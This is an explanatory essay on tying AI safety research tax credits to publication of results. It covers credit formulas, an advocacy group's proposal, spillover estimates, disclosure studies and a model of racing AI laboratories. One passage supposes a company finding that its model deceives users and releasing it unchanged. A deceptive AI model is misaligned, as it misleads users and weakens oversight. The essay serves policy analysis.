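# Conditioning AI safety research tax credits on publication of results

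## What is the credit, and who has proposed tying it to publication?

A tax credit for AI safety research would let a company subtract part of what it spends on making AI systems safer from the tax it owes. Under a publication condition, the company gets the credit, or part of it, only if it makes the results of the credited research public. Governments subsidise business research largely because it benefits other people, who benefit more when they can read the results. But publication can expose trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that the law protects only while the owner keeps it secret. It can also release information hazards, which are true information that causes harm by spreading, such as the details of a working attack on a model.

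AI safety research here means research that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting systems to pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and tests for dangerous capabilities.

### How a research tax credit works

A tax credit is worth much more than a deduction of the same size, because a deduction lowers a company's taxable income while a credit lowers the tax itself. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, a $1 million deduction saves a profitable company $210,000. A $1 million credit saves it $1 million if it owes at least that much tax.

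The United States has had a credit for research of all kinds since 1981. Congress first enacted it as a temporary measure, at 25%, and made it permanent only in 2015. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), describes the two methods that companies now use to claim it. Both start from qualifying research spending, which includes researchers' wages, supplies and part of the cost of contract research, but generally not equipment or buildings. Both pay only on spending above a base:

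- Regular credit = 20% × (this year's research spending − a base tied to the company's past research and sales)
- Alternative credit = 14% × (this year's research spending − half the yearly average of the previous three years)

The base is meant to ensure additionality, so that the credit supports research companies would not otherwise have done. Subsidizing work a company already planned spends public money without producing more research. In practice, the base does this badly. Under the regular method, it can never be less than half of the current year's spending, and nearly all companies hit that floor. Each extra dollar of research then raises their base by fifty cents, which reduces the 20% credit to an effective 10%.

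The alternative method loses about as much, but in a different way. An extra dollar of research spending earns 14 cents this year, but it raises the base by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduces the credit by a little over 2 cents each year. The Congressional Research Service puts the effective rate of the alternative credit at about 8%, and the average across both methods at 8.2%. It concludes that the credit targets additional research no better than a flat credit on all research would.

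A company must also owe tax to use the credit. Broadly, the credit can offset no more than about three quarters of a large company's tax bill, though the company can carry unused amounts back one year and forward up to twenty.

Under either formula, a company gets the same credit whether it publishes its results, patents them or keeps them secret. Yet the main justification for the credit is knowledge spillover, the benefit that others get from a company's research without paying for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) applies the same reasoning to exploratory AI safety research, which companies probably undersupply because so much of the gain goes to others. A publication condition is meant to make the subsidy depend on spillover as well as spending.

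### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The clearest case of such a condition is in *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page outline that the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation circulated in March 2025. The outline argues that commercial pressure leads AI companies to favour fast deployment over safety work. Its main example is OpenAI, which announced in 2023 that it would give 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team working on AI safety. Less than a year later, the team no longer existed and its two leaders had resigned.

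The group proposes a 25% credit on "qualifying investments" in AI security research and responsible development, on top of the existing research credit. To claim it, a company would have to spend more on such research than it did the previous year and publish its findings for the benefit of other developers, "subject to appropriate security considerations and redaction protocols". It would also have to maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company will assess the risks of its models and what safeguards it will apply as they grow more capable. The Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, and could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies on definitions and eligibility. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

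It would cover more than AI safety in the sense given above. The list includes alignment, robustness, interpretability and protection against attack, but also data privacy, bias, governance and "human-AI collaboration". A company could therefore claim the credit for a good deal of work that it would be fairly willing to publish.

Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to put the credit into the 2025 budget reconciliation package, a type of bill that can pass the Senate by simple majority. Although someone has to pay for a subsidy, it looked more likely to win Republican support than a rule, because the party wanted almost no new regulation of the industry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also gives an economic reason to prefer subsidies. In its model, they raise both safety investment and company profits, whereas audits and fines raise safety investment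 but cut profits.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explainer, Haykel gives two reasons for tying the credit to publication. One is the spillover, and the other is oversight, since published findings give outsiders a simple way to judge whether the credit is paying for meaningful research. A publication that serves one purpose may not serve the other. An auditor might be able to confirm from a paper that real work took place, even if rival developers learn nothing new from it. A short note on a useful trick could help every other lab but provide little evidence of how $40 million was spent.

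### What the credit would be worth

Haykel illustrates the credit with an imaginary developer called Matrix, which earned $1 billion before tax in 2024 and spent $40 million on qualifying research. At 21%, Matrix would owe $210 million in tax. A true 25% credit on the research spending would be worth $10 million and reduce the tax to $200 million.

But Haykel then calls the $10 million "the tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which describes a deduction. Exempting $10 million of income from a 21% tax saves $2.1 million, or a little over 5% of what Matrix spent on the research. The group's original outline refers only to a "25 percent tax credit", which most naturally means the full $10 million. The difference matters because the credit is the price the public offers for the company's results, and the explainer supports two prices, one nearly five times the other.

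The requirement that spending rise is also ambiguous. It could set a base, as in the existing research credit, so that the company earns 25% of only the increase. Or it could set a threshold, so that a company whose spending has risen at all earns 25% of the total. Haykel's arithmetic uses the whole $40 million, which implies a threshold. Suppose Matrix had spent $30 million the year before, a figure not in the explainer. The possible readings would then give the following results.

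| Reading | Calculation | Value to Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on all qualifying research | 25% × $40 million | $10 million |
| Credit on the increase only | 25% × $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Tax-exempt income, based on all qualifying research | 21% × 25% × $40 million | $2.1 million |
| Tax-exempt income, based on the increase only | 21% × 25% × $10 million | $525,000 |

A threshold creates odd incentives. Matrix's $40 million of research would earn a $10 million credit if it had spent $39 million the year before, but nothing if it had spent $40 million. A company could keep the full credit for a decade by raising its budget slightly each year, which conflicts with Haykel's claim that the requirement rewards new investment "rather than subsidizing existing investments". Crediting only spending above a base would cost the Treasury far less for each extra dollar of research. But it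 would also shrink the reward for publishing and make it unclear which findings the company has to release, because research budgets do not separate this year's increase from last year's level. Under a threshold, the whole $40 million earns the credit, so the company would have to publish the findings from all of it.

A developer running at a loss owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit gives it no immediate financial incentive to publish. Haykel notes in a footnote that Congress could address this by making the credit refundable, meaning that the government pays out whatever the company cannot use, or by letting the company transfer or trade it. Haykel leaves the choice open.

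### What the proposal leaves undefined

The publication requirement takes up one line of the outline and a short paragraph of the explainer. Haykel adds that publications must meet certain standards, which the Treasury and the IRS would write with advice from other agencies. This is normal for a two-page proposal, and detailed rules often come after a statute, but most of the condition's practical effect would depend on them.

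"Published" could mean a peer-reviewed article, a preprint, a post on the company's own website, or the release of code and data that let others repeat the work. These differ enormously in the burden they place on a company and in how much others can learn from them. "Findings" is also ambiguous. Other laboratories may learn from a failed project to avoid the same approach, but the company that ran it might reasonably think that it has found nothing and has nothing to publish. A company might also run ten projects, publish the two most flattering and claim the credit for all ten.

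Timing is also unresolved, because companies claim credits year by year. A team might finish a study in November, and the paper might still be under review when its employer files a return the following year. The IRS could deny the credit until the paper appears, or grant it on a promise to publish. The second option calls for two rules that Americans for Responsible Innovation does not provide: an embargo, which is a permitted delay between finishing research and publishing it, and recapture, which means taking back a tax benefit when its conditions are not met.

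The redaction clause may leave the most important gap. Neither document specifies who decides what a company may black out. If the company decides, it can redact as much as it likes and keep the credit. If the IRS decides, tax officials will have to judge whether describing a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) would help criminals. The clause also covers "security considerations" but doesn't mention trade secrets. Read strictly, it would let a company withhold instructions for an attack but not a training method that gives it an advantage over competitors. Companies would have a strong incentive to claim that such a method is security-sensitive, since a rival's access to it can always be made to look like a security problem. It is also unclear whether a company could satisfy the publication requirement by giving its full results only to a government body or vetted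 researchers.

### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's credit

Two law professors, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, make a fuller academic case for using the tax system this way in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the *SMU Law Review*. They contend that AI laboratories spend between ten and several hundred times as much on capability as on safety, because the laboratories keep the rewards of powerful AI while the public bears the worst risks. Ordinary regulation could correct this, but American policymakers see regulation as a handicap in a race with China. A tax incentive avoids that objection because it can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

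Their framework has three parts: a dedicated credit for AI safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. The abstract of an earlier draft from 2025, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also lists escalating tax penalties for companies that do not comply. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed that draft, reports that the research incentives would cover verifiable spending on alignment, interpretability, testing against attack and staff training. These incentives are modeled on the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which are medicines for diseases too rare to attract investment otherwise.

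Neither the article's abstract nor Narotzki's account of the draft mentions a duty for companies to share what they find. Under the draft, recapture follows when a company's AI system causes a significant safety failure, and Narotzki lists no recapture for keeping results secret. The public would instead gain knowledge from independent research funded by the penalties.

In a later essay for a general audience, *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) again presents the credit without a publication condition, relying on attestation and audits to check that the money goes to real safety work. He concedes that tax incentives do not fully solve the problem of competitors copying a safety breakthrough that another company paid for, and he turns to patent licensing to address it. Elsewhere in the essay he does propose a publication requirement, but he attaches it to a presidential medal for safety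 research, whose winners would have to publish certain safety practices or tools. An abstract, a review and an essay may not list every term of a tax provision, but all three suggest that a company could claim the credit without publishing its results.

### Bills and enacted law

No legislature is known to have adopted the idea. The reconciliation package that Americans for Responsible Innovation had hoped to use became law on July 4, 2025. Seven months later, the Congressional Research Service listed four credits within the federal research credit, none specific to AI safety: the regular credit, the alternative credit, a credit for basic research at universities and a credit for energy research.

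A limited check of federal bills also found no tax credit for AI safety research, with or without a publication condition. The AI tax credits in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* are for training workers. The AI Workforce Training Act, for example, would refund employers 30% of the cost of AI courses for their staff, up to $2,500 per employee a year, and the American Leadership in AI Act includes a 50% credit for training employees in cybersecurity. The check found no safety research credit in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) either, though the law firm describes that tracker as a selection, not a full list. The check did not cover US states or other countries, so such a bill may exist.

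## Does the spillover argument justify a duty to publish?

The economic argument for a publication condition takes the ordinary case for subsidising research and extends it:

1. A company captures only part of the value of its research, so it does less research than would be best for society.
2. A subsidy can close the gap by paying the company for the value that goes to others.
3. Others get less value when the company keeps its results secret.
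4. The public should therefore pay only for results that the company shares.

Economists broadly accept the first two steps. *Bad breaks* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) names spillovers as one reason why US companies underinvest in research, and *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) describes patents as a highly imperfect remedy. Secrecy usually reduces how much others benefit from research, but rarely to nothing. If secret research still benefits people outside the company, there is still a reason to subsidise it, perhaps at a lower rate.

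### How much of the value goes to others

The standard estimates of research spillovers come from Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. They had to separate two opposing effects that one company's research has on other companies. Firms that work on similar technology can learn from it and become more productive, while firms that sell to the same customers may lose business. If a study combines these effects, they can partly cancel out and make the spillovers look small.

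To solve this, they measured how close companies are in technology and in the market. Two companies are close in technology if their patents fall into the same categories, and close in the market if their sales come from the same industries. For each company, they added up all the others' research spending twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in the market. They then estimated how each total affected the company's sales, patents and market value. Companies in a booming field might all spend more on research and sell more, which would look like a spillover. To rule this out, the researchers used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to the boom.

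The original study covered 705 listed US companies up to 2001, and estimated the return on research at 55% for society and 21% for the company that paid for it. Lucking and his co-authors repeated the exercise with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015, and got 58% and 14%, a ratio of about four to one. Roughly, an extra dollar of research adds 58 cents a year to total output, while the company that paid for it gains 14 cents.

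| Source of the return | Return to the company | Return to society |
|---|---|---|
| Higher output at the company itself | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Business taken from rivals | 10.1% | not counted |
| Learning by other companies | not counted | 54.2% |
| Total | 13.6% | 57.7% |

The calculation treats all companies as the same size and equally connected. It also assumes that when a rival's research lowers companies' market value, half the loss reflects lost output and half reflects lower prices. The precise ratio is therefore less reliable than the finding that society gains much more than the company does. That finding has held up well, since Lucking and colleagues estimate broadly similar returns for 1985 and 2015.

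These figures are good evidence for a subsidy, but they provide very little evidence on whether companies should have a duty to publish. The gap of 44 percentage points arose even though the companies in the sample were free to keep secrets, through whatever channels already spread knowledge. Every company had also applied for at least one patent, and patents are public documents. Estimating how much further results spread once a company publishes them requires separate evidence.

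The estimates also miss most of what safety research is for, because they measure output through company sales and do not count the harm from AI models that people avoid. The true return to society on safety research could therefore be well above 58%, though these data cannot establish that.

Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches. The leading AI laboratories are large and use similar methods, so they may be able to learn an unusual amount from one another. They also compete for many of the same customers, which may give each an unusually strong reason to keep the others from learning from its work.

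### Protection and learning

A company's safety research can benefit people outside the company in two ways. It can make the company's own models safer, which protects anyone those models might otherwise harm, whether or not the company publishes the results. It can also teach rivals and outside researchers something useful, but usually only if the results are published.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the lack of protection as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties. If a model helps someone make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not. A developer that installs a better way to block such images protects potential victims just as well whether or not it discloses how the block works.

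Companies have a commercial reason to do some safety research without a subsidy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* gives the example of hallucinations, where a model presents invented claims as fact. Customers dislike them, so a firm that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Research on rare catastrophes doesn't reliably bring such a reward. As evidence that it is neglected, the paper cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey measured opinions rather than a shortfall in spending, but the case for subsidy is still clearly stronger for catastrophic risks than for flaws that customers notice.

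*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a formal model from October 2026, shows that a developer can underinvest in safety even when publication plays no role. One developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The developer can pay for extra safety training, which reduces accidents for all of its clients. Each client can also train its own version further. The developer recovers only part of the benefit of its safety training through the fees it negotiates. The clients might all be better off if they paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately, so no one makes that deal.

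The shortfall can be large. Suppose clients pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own. The developer's safety data, as a share of the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit, is then:

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the developer's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its general safety data carries over to the clients' tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are one half, the developer collects only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry.

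In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the gain from subsidies depends on who receives them, not on whether results are published. If the developer does more safety work while clients are doing their own safety training, the clients cut back just enough to leave total safety unchanged. Subsidising clients raises total safety, but subsidising the developer does so only once clients have stopped investing. A tax credit claimed mainly by AI developers could therefore pay for work that their clients would have done. This is less of a worry for catastrophic risks, which the paper leaves out, because a client such as a travel agency probably spends nothing on preventing catastrophes and so has nothing to cut.

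The argument that safety research protects people therefore supports a credit with no publication condition. It might support requiring the company to act on its findings, since the research protects people only if the company does so. A company could discover that its model deceives users in certain situations, claim the credit, and release the model unchanged. To prevent that, the government would need evidence that the company had used its findings. A public paper might help provide that evidence, but so might a confidential audit.

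Publication matters because it lets others learn from the research. They can learn even from a failed project that protects no one, and a test for dangerous capabilities becomes more valuable as more developers use it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* distinguishes exploratory research of this kind from refinements to established techniques, such as training models on human ratings of their answers. Several areas of safety research are only a few years old, including methods for getting useful work from an AI system that no one fully trusts. A publication condition is probably most useful in such areas, where a single result can change what everyone else works on.

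Some of what outsiders learn from shared research benefits the company that shared it. *Position* (2025) proposes that laboratories release a small, open model alongside each of their leading models, so that outsiders can study it and develop interpretability tools that also work on the larger one. This supports openness but weakens the case for a large subsidy, because a company that expects to benefit from outside research already has some reason to share. The proposal also raises doubts about what a paper alone can achieve, since outsiders may learn much less from a description of an experiment than from a model on which they can repeat it.

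Laboratories can sometimes learn from each other's research without public release. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the leading laboratories should work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests requiring them to insure against catastrophes, perhaps through a jointly owned mutual insurer that would fund safety research for all its members. The laboratories would then share the costs of the research as well as its benefits. Arrangements like these could spread findings among the companies building the most powerful models without the risks of publishing them. They would do much less for universities, small developers and independent critics.

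Separating protection from learning also changes the ideal subsidy. Suppose each dollar of secret safety research gives outsiders 10 cents' worth of protection, and publishing the results would add 20 cents' worth of learning. With these invented figures, the government should pay about 10% for secret research and 30% for published research. Paying nothing without publication would undervalue secret research, while a flat 25% credit would overpay for it and give companies no reason to publish. The spillover argument therefore supports a publication bonus on top of a base rate for all safety research.

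An all-or-nothing condition makes more sense if secret research provides almost no protection, or if officials cannot tell whether it has protected anyone. The second possibility is serious, but it concerns the difficulty of checking claims and has little to do with spillovers.

### When requiring publication raises welfare

Suppose a government already offers an unconditional credit and is deciding whether to require publication. The change makes society better off if:

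added spillover > harm from misuse + value of research no longer done

Each term should include only what the condition changes. A paper that the company would have published anyway adds no spillover, however useful it is. Harm from misuse counts only if the findings would otherwise have stayed secret. Research counts as lost only if it stops. If a company gives up the credit but continues the same work, no research is lost and the Treasury keeps the money.

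The invented example below shows how much the case for a duty to publish depends on the research that the duty would stop. Under an unconditional credit, companies would do $100 million of safety research and keep it secret. For each dollar of research, publishing adds learning worth 30 cents and causes 5 cents of harm through misuse. Each dollar of secret research is worth 50 cents to society beyond its cost, mostly because it makes models safer.

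| Share of research that stops | Added spillover | Harm from misuse | Value of lost research | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $5 million | $0 | +$25 million |
| 20% | $24 million | $4 million | $10 million | +$10 million |
| 40% | $18 million | $3 million | $20 million | −$5 million |

On these numbers, the condition is worthwhile if less than a third of the research stops. If the secret research were worth only 10 cents beyond its cost, the condition would be worthwhile even if 70% of it stopped. So the more a company's secret safety research protects the public, the riskier it is to require publication.

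An average figure for misuse can also be misleading, because a few findings, such as working methods for defeating safeguards, may account for nearly all the harm. In that case, a rule that forced companies to release everything could fail the test but pass if it exempted those findings.

A company's estimate of what it would lose by publishing should count only partly, if at all, as a loss to society. Suppose Matrix, the imaginary developer in Haykel's explainer, finds a cheap way to make its model resist jailbreaks. Customers switch from its rivals, and it earns an extra $10 million. If Matrix has to publish the method, its rivals copy it and win those customers back. Matrix loses the $10 million, but its rivals gain roughly the same amount. If competition pushes prices down, some of the money goes to customers instead. Publication also means that more models use the method.

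Most of this loss is a transfer from one company to others. Society loses only to the extent that the transfer discourages future research, because a company that expects to lose its advantage may not bother with the next project. The breakdown by Lucking and colleagues suggests that the transfer can be large. Of the 13.6% return that companies earn on research, 10.1 percentage points come from taking business from rivals. Their figures cover all kinds of research in many industries, and safety research may win fewer customers than most. But the figures give good reason to doubt that a trade secret is worth as much to society as to its owner.

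The private loss still matters because the company decides whether to accept the terms. If publishing would cost Matrix $10 million and society only $2 million, Matrix might turn down a $5 million credit and withhold results that were well worth publishing. When the rival that gains is foreign, the government paying for the credit may also see the lost profit as a real loss, even though customers at home still benefit from safer products.

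### Publication in a race between laboratories

Publication might also affect how fast companies develop dangerous technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, which makes models more powerful. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at any one laboratory wipes out the stakes of all three.

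In the main scenario, the three laboratories use half their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%. Gan takes the 18-month and 75% figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations rather than predictions.

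The laboratories move too fast for two reasons: each wants to get ahead of the others, and each ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for them. Gan expresses this as the minimum reduction in risk that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay:

- Racing laboratories: Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 8.3% a month
- Laboratories under a common rule: r = 0.25% a month

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate. κ is how much a one-month lead improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points.

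If every laboratory publishes all its capability findings at once, they all work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead. Each laboratory's research also speeds up all the others, so a laboratory can no longer ignore the danger this creates for them. Both reasons for racing disappear. In this model, complete openness about capabilities therefore slows the race as much as a binding common rule would, and the minimum falls to 0.25% in both cases.

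This result does not justify a publication condition on safety research. Gan says explicitly that publishing safety findings would have different effects, and does not model them. Openness slows capability research by removing the reward for being ahead. If a company also hopes to gain an advantage from its safety research, a duty to publish weakens its incentive to do that research too. The condition may therefore reduce safety research, which is the opposite of what the public wants. Gan's model cannot capture this because it fixes each laboratory's safety effort at 5% of its computing power.

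It can still give a rough idea of why shared safety findings might be valuable. Suppose three laboratories each contribute a third of the total hazard, and one discovers a technique that halves the danger from any model that uses it. If the discoverer keeps the technique secret, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 69%. If all three use it, the chance falls to 50%. This calculation applies Gan's risk formula to a hypothetical technique and holds the speed of the race constant. It shows that when any one laboratory could cause a disaster, protection at a single laboratory is worth much less than the same protection at all of them.

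Some of that gain would probably be lost, because safer technology makes moving fast less dangerous. Gan tests what happens when safety research becomes more productive, the model's closest equivalent to laboratories learning from one another. With a 25% improvement, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. Instead, they increase the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. Sharing would still reduce the risk considerably, but by less than we would expect from simply counting safer models.

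The result on openness also depends on publication being complete and immediate. If laboratories publish after a delay, the one that made the discovery keeps a head start, and if they hold some research back, they again have a private reason to speed up. A credit for safety research would leave most capability research secret, so it would fall far short of the conditions Gan describes. It might still lead laboratories to reveal some capability findings by accident, because the same training methods often make models both safer and more useful.

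Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could read anything the three laboratories published. For capability findings, this could undo the benefit, since a foreign laboratory could use the shared knowledge to get ahead while publishing nothing itself. A public paper cannot be restricted to domestic companies. Safety findings are less of a problem, because if a foreign laboratory copies a technique that only makes its models less dangerous, people in every country are safer, including the taxpayers who funded the research.

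## How much more do others learn when results are published?

Economists have estimated how much more outsiders learn from published results in other fields by studying cases where a change in the law or an accident of timing opened up some results but not others. Most of them use citations, in which a later patent or paper refers to an earlier one, as a sign that knowledge has spread. Follow-on work typically rises by 10% to 40% when access improves. But the cases differ in how much people could already see and in what rights the owner kept, and both differences matter for a tax credit.

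### Ending secrecy, and imposing it

Before 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 changed the rule to publication 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) matched 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003 with the European applications for the same inventions. The European Patent Office had always published at 18 months, so the new law changed the timing only for the US patents. An unusually good invention or a booming field should have raised citations to both, so only a change in the gap between their citations counts as an effect of the law.

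Relative to their twins, US patents filed under the new rule received 5.7% more citations over five years and 14.7% more over ten, though slightly fewer over three. Their first few citations took 25% to 29% less time to arrive. Companies barely changed how often they cited their own earlier patents, which is consistent with the extra citations coming from outsiders who learned something. The most similar patents also became a little less alike, probably because companies could see what others were doing and avoid repeating it.

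These figures may well be too low, because the European version was already public and they measure only what a second, easier-to-find copy added. The effect was larger for inventions whose other copy was in Japanese. On the other hand, US applicants could avoid early publication by giving up foreign patents, and about 9% did. The estimate leaves out these companies, which cared most about secrecy, because it covers only inventions that also have a European version.

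The law also helped some owners find buyers. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that companies signed biomedical licences about 10 months sooner once applications became public earlier.

During the Second World War, the US government ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, which suspended the patent and made disclosure a crime. It lifted almost all of the orders at once in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this difference in duration and compares secret patents with public ones from the same year and technical field.

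Among companies with no contract from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but people did not permanently forget the original ideas.

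Gross found no such loss for companies with research contracts. These companies could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted parties such as military suppliers. This suggests that controlled sharing, which means giving results only to a government body or vetted recipients, can preserve some of the learning. The evidence is weak because contractors differed from other companies in many ways.

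Secrecy orders also seem to have kept inventions out of commercial products. Du Pont's product catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents, compared with about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy. Some follow-on work may therefore have been missing because there was no product to improve, rather than because the patent was hidden. Citation records also begin only in 1947, though Gross got similar results by tracking how new technical words spread through later patents.

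### Making public results easier to find and use

A document can be public and still be hard to get. Before the internet, anyone who wanted to search US patents properly had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of a few patent libraries. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, and the patent office added more until every state had one in 1997. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared patenting within 15 miles of each new patent library with patenting around similar libraries in the same state that held other government documents.

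Patenting near the new libraries rose by 18% in the preferred estimate, or about 3.2 extra patents a year per 100,000 residents. Estimates using other comparison groups ranged from 8% to 20%, and the effect shrank with distance from the library. Because patent rights were the same everywhere, this is unusually clear evidence about learning. The extra patents tended to use technical words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere in the country, as we would expect if inventors were learning from the collection. The gain was largest in chemistry, where patents give the most precise and useful descriptions.

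Libraries applied to join the programme, so some may have joined just as local invention was about to increase. To check this, Furman and colleagues compared the new libraries with places that got theirs later, and still found a gain of 13%. Their method cannot detect any loss of incentive, because if easier access makes companies everywhere less willing to invest in research, patenting falls near both groups of libraries.

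Scientific papers provide a more recent version of the same test. In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring free online access to the research it funds, which raised the share of funded articles freely available online by 50 percentage points. Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, counted references to papers in the body of patents, where inventors describe the work they drew on. Patents cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often after the mandate. The US Department of Energy imposed a similar rule on its 17 national laboratories from 2014. Probst, Lohmann and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Scientific Research and Technological Development*, found that patents used the affected articles 42% more.

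Academic citations to NIH papers seem to have risen much less, probably because most university researchers could already get past the paywall. Openness helps people who previously lacked access. The scientists who wrote the NIH papers would have published them anyway, so both results measure the value of removing a paywall rather than of revealing a company's secrets.

In 2001 Celera, a private company, published a draft of the human genome that anyone could read but not freely use. Academics could use it for non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to sell a product based on one of Celera's genes had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the publicly funded Human Genome Project sequenced that gene too, and the project had sequenced them all by 2003.

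Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed 1,682 Celera genes. By 2009 they had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001, and about 3% had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted medically promising genes first. To address this, Williams also tested whether research on a gene increased after its restriction ended, and compared Celera genes whose restrictions ended in 2002 with those whose restrictions ended in 2003. Earlier research interest did not predict the year a gene's restriction ended.

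Celera's control seems to have reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Knowledge about the genes freed in 2003 stayed roughly a year behind knowledge about those freed in 2002, so even a short restriction had lasting effects. Williams cites a similar finding that ending DuPont's restrictions on genetically engineered mice raised citations to the related papers by 20% to 40%.

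A rule that only requires companies to publish a paper could have the same weakness. A developer could publish a safety method, patent it, and refuse to let rivals use it. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require developers to let others use the method.

But Celera's control may also have sped up the sequencing of the genome. The public project aimed to finish in 2005 until Celera entered the race, then moved its target to 2003. Williams does not estimate the value of finishing sooner, and suggests that a public body might have done better by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data. A tax credit tied to publication resembles that arrangement, with the important difference that it is based on what a company spent rather than what its results are worth.

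### What disclosure does to the company's own research

Companies might respond to a duty to publish by doing less research, but evidence from the 1999 patent law is somewhat reassuring. Hegde and colleagues compared listed companies by how much the law was likely to speed up publication of their patents. Companies with an expected speed-up about 16 months larger raised their research spending by roughly 4%. They calculate that the government would have to raise the research tax credit by between 6 and 16 percentage points to get the same increase.

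The law apparently didn't harm inventors, though twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned the Senate that it would. One reason is that inventors kept their patents. They could still stop competitors from copying the invention after the patent was granted, and could often claim royalties for use between publication and grant. A safety credit would offer money in return for publication, but no exclusive right.

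European accounting rules show what can happen when companies must reveal something valuable without such protection. Limited companies above a certain size must publish full accounts, including a discussion of their strategy and research, while smaller ones can usually publish much less. Each country sets its own size limits, so the same kind of company may have to report fully in one country but not in another. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used these differences to study innovation in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. The innovation data came from confidential surveys, so companies had no competitive reason to hide new products.

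In the final version, published in 2025, Breuer and colleagues found that forcing another 10% of an industry's companies to report was associated with a 5% fall in the share that innovate. The average company also spent less on innovation, but total spending across the industry did not fall because a few large companies spent more. Companies did less innovation of their own, but imitation did not fall. The effect was even worse in local markets in Germany, which began seriously enforcing its reporting rules only in 2007: total innovation spending there fell, mainly in niches with just one or two small companies.

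Unlike research papers, accounts show competitors where the profits are but seldom how the product works. The largest companies also had to report under every version of the rules, so the shift towards them may partly reflect which companies were newly affected. Still, the result is a reason for concern about small AI safety companies. A start-up whose only asset is a better way to detect deception in models could lose its business by publishing it, because a large developer could build the method into its own product with little effect on the rest of its business.

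The patent and accounting results are compatible. Disclosure seems to do little damage to a company's own research when the company has another way to profit from that research, such as a patent or a large existing business. It is more likely to drive companies out of research when secrecy is their main protection. Breuer and colleagues also found that larger companies relied more on patents. Patents would help an AI company protect a published method, but they would also bring back the restrictions that held up research on Celera's genes.

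### What carries over to AI safety

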